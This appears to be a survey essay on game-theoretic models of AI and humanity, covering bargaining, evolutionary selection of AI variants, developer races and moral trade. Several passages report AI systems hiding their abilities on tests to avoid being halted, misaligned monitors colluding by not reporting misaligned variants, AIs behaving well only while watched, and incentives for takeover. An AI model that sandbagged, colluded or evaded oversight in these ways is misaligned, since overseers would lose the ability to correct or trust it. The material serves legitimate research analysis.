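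| AI capability $\kappa$ | Required alignment $\alpha^*$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The individual numbers mean little because they depend on the units used for payoffs. Multiplying people's payoff by ten would lower the requirement at capability 10 from 0.93 to 0.58 without changing how the AI has to behave.

The rise towards 1 depends on the AI having insatiable goals, but not on the units. Mohseni assumes that as capability grows, the value of extra resources to the AI grows without limit relative to their value to people. He solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. When the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, about 42 per cent of the combinations required alignment of 0.9 or more, and otherwise none did. These percentages reflect the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

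The AI's measure of human welfare must also track what people actually get. If the AI puts a weight of 0.93 on a measure and only half of that measure tracks what people get, its effective alignment is 0.87. Mohseni also finds that unless someone reliably penalises less aligned variants, they can displace aligned ones.

### Promises and hidden abilities

If people expect worse terms later, they may stop AI development while they still can. In Mohseni's two-period model, people can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI after the first period and keep the current deal. If they don't, they must bargain again from a weaker position. They may halt even when continuing could benefit both sides, because they cannot trust the AI to share the gains.

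Partial alignment can make cooperation harder to sustain. In one example, capability rises from 2 to 100, and Mohseni varies the AI's later independence and bargaining power. If the AI doesn't care about people, people halt wastefully in 65 per cent of cases. With alignment of 0.8, the figure rises to 86 per cent, because people already have a good deal and so have more to lose. It falls to 43 per cent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

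A binding promise about the later division would prevent all the wasteful halts. But it would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforces it, so Mohseni recommends building such commitment devices while people still have leverage.

People also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to underperform on tests. So does an aligned AI, if it is capable and values continuing to operate. Mohseni proves that all capable systems hide their ability if hiding is easy enough, tests are unreliable enough, and capable systems are rare enough that people let an AI continue when it appears weak. Because aligned and misaligned systems both hide their ability in that case, hiding it is not evidence of misalignment.

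### Which people keep their leverage

An AI may depend on human help without depending on any particular group of humans. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they will compete to offer it better terms until a group gets no more from a deal than it would without one. A group keeps leverage only if it supplies something the AI cannot get from another group. The groups could also act together, but they would then face the usual difficulties of a cartel.

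Mohseni illustrates this with an elite, 5 per cent of the population, that controls computing chips and their supply chain. The elite maintains its standard of living without any alignment until $\theta$ reaches about 0.92. Everyone else needs alignment of 0.81 to maintain theirs when $\theta$ is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. This gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If they had the same bargaining power as the elite and the same amount to lose, they would need no alignment at $\theta = 0.5$.

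The example matters for proposals to control AI by controlling chips. Such control may preserve human leverage, but only for whoever holds the chips. Everyone else's welfare then depends on how that group treats them.

Competition among AI systems helps people, within limits. Suppose two or more systems bid to work with the human population, and people can work with only one. The bidding raises people's share to $1-\theta$, the most that any of the systems would offer. With $s = 2$, people get 80 per cent of the resources when $\theta = 0.2$, and their payoff is 26 per cent above its level before AI. When $\theta = 0.8$, they get 20 per cent of the resources, and their payoff is 48 per cent below that level. Competition gives people the full value of their help but cannot increase that value. Copies of the same model might also bargain as one party instead of competing.

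### Why the outcome may be better

If the AI's goals are satiable, it may need only modest resources and have little reason to take what people have. Mohseni accepts this argument for people who care only about consumption. If people also want to be able to correct the AI, it must care about them enough to accept correction. The more effectively they can correct it, the more it must care, because it has more to lose from being corrected.

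Economic growth could also reduce the share of resources that people need. If $s$ rises in proportion to capability, from 2 to 200 as $\kappa$ goes from 1 to 100, people need only half a per cent of the resources to match their old standard of living. The required alignment then stays at 0.58. This is a good reason to doubt that the requirement must approach 1. But an independent AI that cares nothing for people has no reason to give them even half a per cent, and there are physical limits to how little land, food and energy people can live on.

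Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one side is better at everything. Suppose an hour of an AI's time is worth 100, and a repair takes the AI one hour and a person five. The AI gains if it pays the person less than 100 for the repair. But this assumes that AI time is scarce. If another copy of the AI can do the repair for 1, the person can charge at most 1. Mohseni adds that people must contribute more than the share they need to live as they did before. Horses could still pull loads after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

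An AI that does not need people might leave them alone. If it wanted nothing they owned, they could keep their old standard of living even if talks failed. Mohseni accepts this too. But an AI could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

Finally, laws might protect people whatever an AI wants. Mohseni replies that property and contract rights lose their support as the AI's gains from trading with people disappear. Salib and Goldstein set aside AI systems that need nothing from people, so this doesn't refute their proposal, which could still keep the peace while AI depends on human help.

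*Against Coercion* suggests that legal protection might last longer because AI systems would also need laws to protect them from one another, and this need doesn't depend on how useful people are. Those laws would protect people only if AI systems could not safely remove human rights from them while keeping their own. Mohseni also asks who would enforce the law. An AI enforcer would have to care about people, and a constraint built into every AI would itself be a form of alignment.

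### When there are more than two players

Most of these models treat all people, or all AI systems, as one player, so they leave out conflicts within each side. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a single player representing all people decides whether to attack and receives the gains from trade. In reality, a company might decide to shut an AI down when most of the gains from trading with it would have gone to others. The company could then have a reason to attack even if people as a whole would prefer peace.

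*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* argues that one AI and one human authority cannot have a stable peace if the AI would lose nothing by taking over. It conjectures that with several AI systems, even one with such an incentive could destabilise everything and draw the rest into conflict. The paper doesn't prove this conjecture or specify the game that the systems would play.

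If the conjecture is right, having many systems makes peace harder to maintain. If each of 100 systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of having an incentive to take over, the chance that at least one has it is 63 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that an aligned minority would protect people would look much weaker. But a system's incentive also depends on the other systems. In the one-AI model every takeover succeeds, whereas rivals who would resist a takeover make it less attractive and may remove the incentive altogether.

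Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, model two people and an AI as separate players. In their trading game, there is one unit of money, and whoever has it decides how to spend it. Calling the two people Bill and Rose, the rewards are:

| Who has the money | Buys from Bill | Buys from Rose | Buys from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | – | 5 | 100 |
| Rose | 100 | – | 80 |
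| AI | 30 | 30 | 1000 |

The AI always does its own work and keeps the money. If Bill buys from it, he gets 100 once and never sees the money again. If he buys from Rose, he gets only 5, but she spends the money with him and he can buy again two periods later. With discount factor $\gamma$, buying from Rose is worth

$$\frac{5}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which is more than 100 if $\gamma$ is above about 0.975. In the resulting equilibrium, Bill and Rose buy only from each other. Yang and colleagues present this as people turning down a better supplier because of where the money goes next. That is true only of Bill, since Rose gets more from Bill than from the AI anyway.

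The boycott would be much harder to sustain in a large population. If the money had to pass through 100 people before it returned to Bill, and he still got 5 each time, he would need a discount factor above about 0.9995. And in a real economy, most of his income would come from people whose spending doesn't depend on his. Each person would then gain by buying from the AI while the others kept the money circulating.

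## Which AI variants and strategies spread over time?

Most of the models so far assume that players work out what is best for them. In evolutionary game theory, each player instead follows a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common because others copy them. This approach suits AI systems, which companies constantly copy, modify and retire.

### Copying what works

The standard model is the replicator equation. If $x_i$ is the share of the population using strategy $i$, $\pi_i$ is that strategy's average payoff and $\bar\pi$ is the average payoff of the whole population, the share changes at the rate

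$$\dot x_i = x_i(\pi_i - \bar\pi).$$

Suppose people in a large population pair up at random to play the game with the caps. Keeping the cap always earns 1 more than giving it away, so the share $x$ of keepers grows at the rate $x(1-x)$. This share rises from 1 to 99 per cent in about nine units of time, while the average payoff falls from about 2 to about 1. Selection favours strategies that do better than the others around them, even if everyone ends up worse off.

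A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a small group using any other strategy does worse. Let $u(s,t)$ be the payoff of strategy $s$ against strategy $t$. Then $s$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $t$, either $u(s,s) > u(t,s)$, or $u(s,s) = u(t,s)$ and $u(s,t) > u(t,t)$. Keeping the cap is stable because a lone giver among keepers gets 0 while the keepers get 1.

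Selection can also preserve a mixture. In the earlier game of Chicken, if a share $x$ of the population dares, a darer earns $5-14x$ on average and a swerver $3-2x$, so

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(2-12x).$$

Darers spread when they make up less than one sixth of the population and decline when they make up more, so the population settles at one sixth darers. Neither daring nor swerving is stable by itself. Calculating players also dare with probability one sixth in the equilibrium described earlier, but here the population reaches that share without any calculation.

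### When misaligned variants take over

Mohseni applies the replicator equation to AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share $x_a$ and keeps $1-x_a$. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors detect it with probability $q$ and remove a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources, so it keeps $1-\sigma q$ on average. The misaligned share $z$ therefore changes at the rate

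$$\dot z = z(1-z)(x_a - \sigma q).$$

Misaligned variants spread if the expected sanction, $\sigma q$, is smaller than the share $x_a$ that aligned variants leave to people. If $x_a = 0.3$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, the expected sanction is 0.4, which is larger than $x_a$, so misaligned variants die out however many there are at the start.

This changes if the monitors come from the same AI population and misaligned monitors report nothing. The detection probability is then $0.8(1-z)$, which falls as misaligned variants spread.

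| Misaligned share | Detection probability | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Misaligned variants take over if their share of the population starts above $1 - 0.3/0.4 = 0.25$, and die out if it starts below. This tipping point falls as aligned variants leave people more. If they left people 0.35 instead of 0.3, it would be 0.125. At 0.4 it would be zero, so even a tiny misaligned share would take over.

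Even AI systems that all care about people may not sustain that care, because it is a public good among them. If one system gives people resources, every system that cares about people benefits. Mohseni proves that in equilibrium a system gives only if every system that cares more gives all it has.

In his model, a well-aligned AI system can't protect people for long if a slightly less aligned one can outgrow it. For example, two systems could have the capability of 10 at which a single AI with all the bargaining power needed alignment of 0.93. The first has alignment of 0.95 and 80 per cent of the resources, and the second has alignment of 0.90 and the rest. The first gives resources to people until they have about 67 per cent of the total, which leaves it with 13 per cent. The second would start giving only if people had less than 29 per cent, so it keeps its whole 20 per cent and grows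 faster. Eventually the first system is too small to matter, and people are left with 29 per cent of the resources and a payoff about 30 per cent below its level before AI.

Mohseni also simulated a population in which 80 per cent of AI systems start with alignment of at least 0.99, while capability rises from 1 to 1,000 and people gradually lose leverage. Without selection, people's average payoff falls below its pre-AI level when capability reaches about 180. With slow, medium and fast selection, this happens at capability levels of about 110, 30 and 7.

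### Cooperative AI agents among people

Developers could also add AI agents with fixed strategies to a human population in the hope that people will copy them. Whether this works depends on how people learn. In a common model, a person with payoff $\pi_A$ looks at a random member of the population with payoff $\pi_B$ and copies that member's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_B-\pi_A)}}.$$

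If $\beta$, the strength of selection, is close to 0, people copy almost at random. If it is large, they nearly always copy whoever does better.

Suppose ten AI agents that always give away their caps join 100 people. Giving still earns 1 less than keeping, but the agents never change, so people always have a giver to copy. The number of people who give settles around $10/(e^\beta-1)$, which is 95 if $\beta = 0.1$ but only 6 if $\beta = 1$.

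Agents that give only to givers work differently because they can make giving earn more than keeping. This happens when they make up more than half of the population, and people will then switch to giving however strong selection is. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) finds a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where agents that help everyone promote more cooperation under weak selection and agents that help only cooperators promote more under strong selection. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), Hintze and Adami (2026) found that agents that mimic players also help cooperation emerge in a public-good game.

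AI agents that cooperate unconditionally can lead people to cooperate less. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an evolutionary model in which this happened once the AI agents around people were cooperative enough.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) compares generous AI agents with strict ones. A proposer offers a receiver either half or a tenth of a sum of money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, and any proposer can meet any receiver. With $\beta = 0.1$, a single AI receiver that refuses low offers is enough to make fair offers and fair demands the norm. With $\beta = 100$, AI proposers that always offer half have no effect, because receivers who accept anything earn just as much from them as receivers who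 insist on half.

Song and colleagues calculate that about 58 strict AI receivers are enough at $\beta = 100$, but this looks too low. With 58 strict receivers, a proposer who makes low offers still earns 0.57 on average if all the human receivers accept them, compared with 0.5 for a fair offer. Fair offers earn more only when there are more than 80 strict receivers. The calculation compares extremely small probabilities, so rounding may have affected it.

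The structure of a network can change how many committed AI agents, who never change strategy, are needed to influence a population. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) simulates 900 agents who deceive, tell the truth, or tell the truth and investigate others. A deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 from a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 relative to an investigator, whose payoff is lowered by checking. Each strategy beats one and loses to another, so the population tends to cycle between them. Agents add up their payoffs from all their partners and tend to copy partners with higher totals. The table shows where the committed agents have the largest effect.

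| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Resulting deceivers | Committed investigators | Resulting truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free (a few agents have very many partners) | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Committed truth-tellers increase deception because they give deceivers someone to exploit. Committed investigators make deception unprofitable, and since truth-tellers do better than investigators, honesty spreads.

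Song and colleagues conclude that adding committed agents beyond these peaks weakens the effect. This weakening may be partly an artefact. They describe the percentages as shares of the agents that can change strategy, but in the fully connected population, 70 and 80 per cent are exactly the shares left after subtracting the committed agents. The payoffs also imply that all other agents end up deceiving when more than 30 per cent are committed truth-tellers, and telling the truth when more than 20 per cent are committed investigators. If the percentages are really shares of the whole population, they fall beyond the peak simply because fewer agents are left to influence.

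Experiments with real people give only limited support to such models. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played ten rounds of a public-good game in groups that included a bot. Average contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40, and they differed little whether the bot always contributed, reciprocated or never contributed. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with the language model GPT-5.2. A chat beforehand raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 from 49 to 84 per cent. People reciprocated with other people but tended to cooperate with GPT-5.2 unconditionally, so they did not exploit its cooperation as the game-theoretic models would predict. These games were short, and they don't show what people would learn over years.

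### Races between developers

Developers' strategies can spread in the same way. In a series of models by Han and co-authors, which began with *To regulate or not* (2019), developers race to dominate a market with AI. Safe developers pay a cost $c$ in every round, while unsafe ones skip it and work $s$ times as fast. Each round, two competitors share a benefit $b$ in proportion to their speed. According to the payoff formula in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a developer gets these amounts per round if $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $s = 1.5$:

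| | Competitor is safe | Competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Suppose that an unsafe developer also loses everything with probability $p$, and leave out the prize for winning the race. There are then three cases:

- If $p$ is below 0.5, developers earn more when all are unsafe, and unsafe development spreads.
- If $p$ is between 0.5 and about 0.64, they would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe development still spreads from an even mix of the two.
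- If $p$ is above about 0.64, safe development is better for them and spreads from an even mix.

Only the middle case needs regulation. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing all unsafe development helps there but suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low. For example, with $p = 0.1$, forcing everyone to be safe would reduce each developer's earnings from 1.8 to 1. Punishing only developers who break a voluntary safety commitment greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle case without this over-regulation.

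However, the original model assumes that only unsafe developers bear the risk they create. If each disaster also reduced the public's payoff by 10 units, safe development would be better even at $p = 0.1$. The case against strict rules for low-risk development therefore depends on disasters doing little harm to anyone other than the developers.

### Breeding or natural selection?

In Mohseni's model, variants that keep more resources become more common. In practice, companies decide which models to train and copy, and customers decide which to use. People disagree about whether these choices will favour the same traits as natural selection does.

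Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will favor selfish AI systems. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some differences affect how much they reproduce, and offspring inherit them. AI systems meet all three. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents and give them more autonomy, and he thinks these agents will tend to be deceptive and seek power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense, whatever the system's motives. One example is helping to develop models that are more intelligent but harder to interpret.

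Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Which traits spread depends largely on who does the selecting, which the conditions don't cover. As long as people control which AI systems get copied, selfish systems should be at a disadvantage. Competition doesn't necessarily change this, since aircraft became safer while airlines competed for passengers.

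Mohseni's condition can fit both views, because he counts retiring a misaligned variant as a sanction by the developer. If developers delete every copy of a variant they catch, $\sigma$ is 1, and with $x_a = 0.3$ they need to catch only 30 per cent of misaligned variants. So Boudry and Friederich could be right even if developers' tests are fairly poor.

But the breeders have to select against harmful traits. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people have also bred dogs to fight, and that armies may want lethal AI. Customers can also reward bad traits unintentionally. In El and Zou's simulations, buyers preferred sales pitches from models that had learned to misrepresent products more often. The comparison with aircraft is weakest when AI systems harm outsiders, because airline passengers have a personal stake in safety, while a customer may have no such stake in what an AI system does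 to others.

An AI system might also behave well only while people are testing it. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would scheme this way only if it were already selfish, and selection was supposed to explain how it became selfish. This is a good objection to the evolutionary argument, though they accept that deceptive AI could still arise in other ways. A harmful trait can also survive without any scheming if the tests don't measure it.

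Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if AI systems reproduced without human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They warn that AI capable of evolving may emerge soon. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that today's systems are fully domesticated, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. A reader of his essay cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that agents can already escape control. For natural selection to start, escaped agents would also have to make lasting copies of themselves that differ from one another and pass those differences on.

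## How do groups with opposed values form coalitions and compromise?

Miller asked about millions of groups as well as billions of individuals. One person may belong to a church, a trade union and a political party that want different things from the same law, so a modeller can't simply add each group as another player.

A group may not have a utility function. If a town decides by majority vote, its preferences can form a cycle, as with the clinic, the school and the park. The town could let a mayor decide, but leaders have interests of their own. Suppose a country would lose 10 units and gain 6 from a war. A leader who bears a twentieth of the losses and receives a fifth of the gains has a net gain of 0.7, while the country has a net loss of 4.

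The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that some groups will barely act at all. Suppose a tariff would earn five producers 2 million each and cost ten million consumers 1.50 each. Consumers would lose 15 million in total, and producers would gain only 10 million. But if lobbying for the tariff costs 1 million, any one producer would gain by paying for it alone, while no consumer would spend more than 1.50 to fight the tariff. Olson concluded that large groups usually need compulsion or "selective incentives", benefits only for members, such as insurance from a union.

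People march and donate more than this argument predicts, partly because they find acting on their convictions rewarding. Still, the groups that bargain with one another are unlikely to represent people's values fairly, and a mild concern shared by a billion people may have no one to speak for it.

### Three groups and a fixed sum

A coalition game assigns a value $v(S)$ to every possible coalition $S$, which is the total its members can secure without anyone else's help. If $x_i$ is what group $i$ receives, a division of the total is in the core when

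$$\sum_i x_i = v(N) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every coalition } S,$$

where $N$ is the coalition of everybody. This is the same idea of the core as in the economy of Bills and Roses, but with majority voting the core can be empty.

Suppose three groups divide 12 units by majority vote, so any two of them can take everything. If they start with 4 each, A and B can vote themselves 6 each and leave C nothing. C can then offer B a split of 8 for B and 4 for C, after which A can make C a better offer, and so on. A stable division would have to give every pair at least 12 units, or at least 36 across the three pairs. That sum counts each group twice, so the groups would need at least 18 units in total. No division is stable because there are only 12.

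Every one of these divisions is Pareto-efficient, so nothing is wasted except the effort of renegotiating. The game becomes more stable if the three groups can produce more together than any two can take by breaking away:

| Total if all three cooperate | Total for any two alone | Stable divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | none |
| 18 | 12 | only 6, 6, 6 |
| 24 | 12 | any in which no group gets more than 12 |

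A stable division can be unfair, such as 12, 12 and 0 in the last row. A veto can also make the game stable, but if A can veto any deal, the only stable division gives A all 12 units, because B and C undercut each other to become A's partner. A group that controls something AI systems need would have similar leverage.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when a vote covers two or more issues at once, majority rule usually has no stable outcome, and a series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. Real parliaments are more stable, largely because they have rules about who may propose what and parties that punish defectors.

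### Moving instead of voting

Groups with different values may not need a joint decision if they can live apart. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people will move to the town whose taxes and services suit them best, and that this can be efficient. His argument assumes that there are many towns, that moving is free and doesn't affect anyone's income, that people know what each town offers, and that no town's choices affect other towns.

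Economists study a more general version called a hedonic game, in which people care only about who else is in their own community. A sorting is stable if no set of people would all prefer to leave and form a new community together. A stable sorting may not exist. Suppose A would rather live with B than with C, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B. If each would rather live in a pair than alone or as a threesome, the person left out of any pair can tempt one of its members away.

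A stable sorting exists if every collection of people contains a group that all its members like at least as much as any other they could form within that collection. That group forms first, and none of its members has a reason to leave. The same reasoning applies to everyone who remains. For example, if each person wants one housemate with values as close as possible to their own, the two most similar people pair up first, then the two most similar people among those left.

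Sorting can also fail when liking isn't mutual. If Bill wants to live near Rose and Rose wants to live away from Bill, she keeps moving and he keeps following. This stops if communities can refuse newcomers, but then some people may have nowhere good to go. Separate communities also don't satisfy people who care how others live, even in other communities.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that such preferences can put personal freedom in conflict with efficiency. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned for its sex scenes, and two men usually called Prude and Lewd.

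| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

In Sen's example, Prude would rather read a book himself than see Lewd corrupted by it, and Lewd thinks reading it would do Prude good. If each man decides for himself what he reads, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. But both men would prefer that Prude read it instead. The outcomes where only Prude reads it and where neither does are both Pareto-efficient, so letting each man choose leads to the only inefficient outcome. Sen proved that no rule that works for all possible preferences can both respect unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over one private matter each.

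A common reply is that the two men can make a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, leaving both happier. On this view, rights only determine where bargaining starts, as in Coase's theorem. Sen answered that enforcing the contract would require someone to check that Prude really reads the book and that Lewd never does, which would be alarming in a free society. He also doubted that people who value liberty would want to make deals based on their preferences about other people's private lives. The contract therefore restores efficiency, but it may undermine the freedom that the rights were meant to protect.

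### Moral trade

Other deals between people with opposed values need less intrusion. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, and her friend Paul cares about global poverty. She gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and in return he gives up meat. Each thinks the world is better for it.

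Groups can also gain by trading concessions. Suppose one group campaigns for animals and another wants to protect a sacred hill. The first gives up its plan to build an animal hospital on the hill, and the second gives up factory-farmed meat. Each concession costs the group that makes it 1 and is worth 3 to the other, so each group gains $3-1=2$. But if one group breaks its promise while the other keeps its own, the first gains 3 and the second loses 1. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so the groups need some way to enforce the deal.

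Even direct opponents can trade if they agree about something else. Ord imagines a supporter and an opponent of gun control who each plan to give $1,000 to rival campaigns but could both give to Oxfam instead. The deal can still work if they disagree about some facts. If each believes their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each expects the two donations together to help their side only as much as a net $500 donation. They should still prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match Republican and Democratic donors in this way, but it closed before any trades took place, presumably for legal reasons.

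Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust, of two kinds. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is keeping its promise, and receipts, repeated dealings and money in escrow can help with it. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing anyway, which no contract can establish. If the second group would have given up meat anyway with probability $q$, the first group's expected gain is $3(1-q)-1$, which is positive only if $q$ is below two thirds.

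Some evidence suggests that people are open to such deals. In an early draft of *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) reports two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Large majorities were willing to redirect political donations to a neutral cause if an opponent did the same, and a smaller majority accepted a similar deal over abortion. People with stronger views were less willing, and their main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word. Some people who agree to a deal in a survey might also not keep it in practice.

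Pelc also explains why polarisation makes moral trade harder. Trade works best when each side is nearly indifferent to what the other cares about most. If party loyalty leads the animal campaigners to care as much about building on the hill as the other group cares about protecting it, they lose 3 by conceding and gain nothing overall from the swap.

### Compromise instead of a fight

Groups may also compete for control of the same thing. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to prevent the suffering in them, racing to build a powerful AI. The winner gets its way completely, which is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. With even odds, each side has an expected payoff of 50.

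A compromise could give each side about 60. The welfarists could remove the animals the ecologists care about least, such as many insects, and leave the large ones. Tomasik illustrates the best available compromises with the curve $E = 100 - W^2/100$, where $W$ is the welfarists' utility and $E$ is the ecologists'. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, Nash's bargaining solution gives the ecologists about 89 and the welfarists about 33. Both do better than they would by fighting, but Tomasik accepts that power determines the terms.

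The economist Robin Hanson made a similar claim, and Econlib (2009) objected that some parties may have a comparative advantage in conflict. In Tomasik's model, such an advantage doesn't by itself prevent a deal, because the side that is better at fighting gets better terms. The deal fails if the two sides disagree too much about who is stronger. On the same curve, no compromise satisfies both if each puts its own chance of winning above about 62 per cent.

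Some groups would also rather gamble than compromise. If a group's utility is the square of its resources, half the resources give it only a quarter of the maximum utility, so it would prefer an even chance of getting everything or nothing to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such values are rare. A more common difficulty is that people often become less willing to compromise on something they hold sacred when offered money for it, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value in return.

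With more than two groups, a compromise that every group prefers to fighting can still fail because two of them would do better by making their own deal, as in the division of 12 units. Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli's survey of the causes of war, which Tomasik cites, lists coalitions that block every possible agreement and leaders whose incentives differ from their people's.

### Threats and feigned values

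A threat can involve the same numbers as a moral trade. Suppose the group that wants to protect the hill doesn't care about animals. It threatens to open a new factory farm, which would leave it 1 worse off and the animal campaigners 3 worse off, unless the campaigners pay it 2. Paying leaves the campaigners 2 worse off instead of 3, but they would have lost nothing if the other group had never learned what they care about.

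The only difference from a trade is the baseline. One rule is to pay a group only for changing what it would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. But this requires the kind of counterfactual knowledge that Ord says is hardest to get. He accepts that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop, but he expects people to stop offering to pay if the offers make things worse overall. This is too optimistic if many people make offers separately, because each buyer may gain from their own offer while the bad incentive it creates mostly harms other buyers.

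The campaigners could commit never to pay. If the other group believes them, it gains nothing by making a threat. But if that group has already committed to carrying out its threat, the farm opens and both sides lose, as when neither driver swerves in a game of Chicken. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to make such clashes less harmful.

Groups can also exaggerate how much they would lose from a concession. In the original swap, the second group could claim that it would lose 2.5 by giving up meat and demand an extra payment of 1.5. The first group would still gain 0.5, so it might agree. If both groups exaggerate, they may miss a deal that would have helped them both, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem predicts.

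### Would greater wealth make compromise easier?

Drexler argued in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that people would have much less reason to fight if technology gave humanity a thousand times as many resources. A 2024 essay with the same title makes the argument with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of resources is worth the same.

Suppose two sides each have half of everything, and the total is about to grow. One side can accept half of the new total or try to take 90 per cent of it. If it tries and fails, it keeps only what it has now. If the total will grow by half, that side should try even if the risk of failure is as high as 59 per cent. If the total will grow a thousandfold, that side should try only if the risk is below about 8 per cent, because half of the new total already provides most of what it could gain.

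According to the essay, people may still fight over status, power over others and security. Its argument holds only if they foresee the growth and treat it as a single decision. It also depends heavily on diminishing returns. For a side whose utility is proportional to its resources, the highest acceptable risk in the thousandfold case is about 44 per cent.

Moral views can be of this second kind. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may value the last galaxy as much as the first. Such views are a central issue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), in which Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine whether trade among moral views could lead to a future that is nearly as good as possible. They doubt that most people will come to share the correct moral view, so they consider trade the more promising route.

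In the best case, people with ordinary values get the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, get all the other galaxies. Both then have nearly everything they want. Two groups can also use the same resources to satisfy both their values, for instance by creating beings that are both blissful and wise. But trade achieves little between groups that each want as much as possible of one very specific thing. Similar values don't necessarily help, since two people who want everyone to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

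Threats could undo these gains. On many moral views, bad things weigh more than good ones. Suppose that resources spent carrying out threats do 50 times as much harm as the same resources could do good. If 1 per cent of resources are spent this way and the rest are used well, about half the possible value is lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct values may be less willing to make threats, so those people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. The two authors think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, but aren't sure everyone would accept a legal system that did so.

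They also warn that trade is less likely to help if a majority bans things that only a minority values, or if a few people hold all the power, since those few may not include anyone with the correct view.

Some gains also require far more than two parties. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy and can use it for themselves or for something that everyone values. Suppose a galaxy is worth 1 to its owner if used selfishly, and 0.00001 to every person if put to the shared use. If everyone chooses the shared use, each person gets 10 instead of 1. But Olson's problem arises here, because no agreement among fewer than 100,000 people would leave its members better off, and people who stay out of a larger agreement do better than those who join.

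### What AI could change

The effects of AI on coalitions are mostly inferred from these models. AI delegates could make large groups easier to organise. In the tariff example, ten million consumers could fund a rival campaign with ten cents each, and delegates could collect pledges that take effect only if enough people sign. That would give widely shared concerns a better chance of being heard. But consumers would still be tempted to let others pay, and the producers would have delegates too.

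AI delegates could also re-form coalitions much faster than people can. Human alliances last partly because building new ones takes time and trust. If delegates could find and sign a better deal within seconds, three groups dividing a fixed sum might change partners constantly. Contracts that forbid leaving could prevent this, but then the first two groups to sign could permanently shut out the third.

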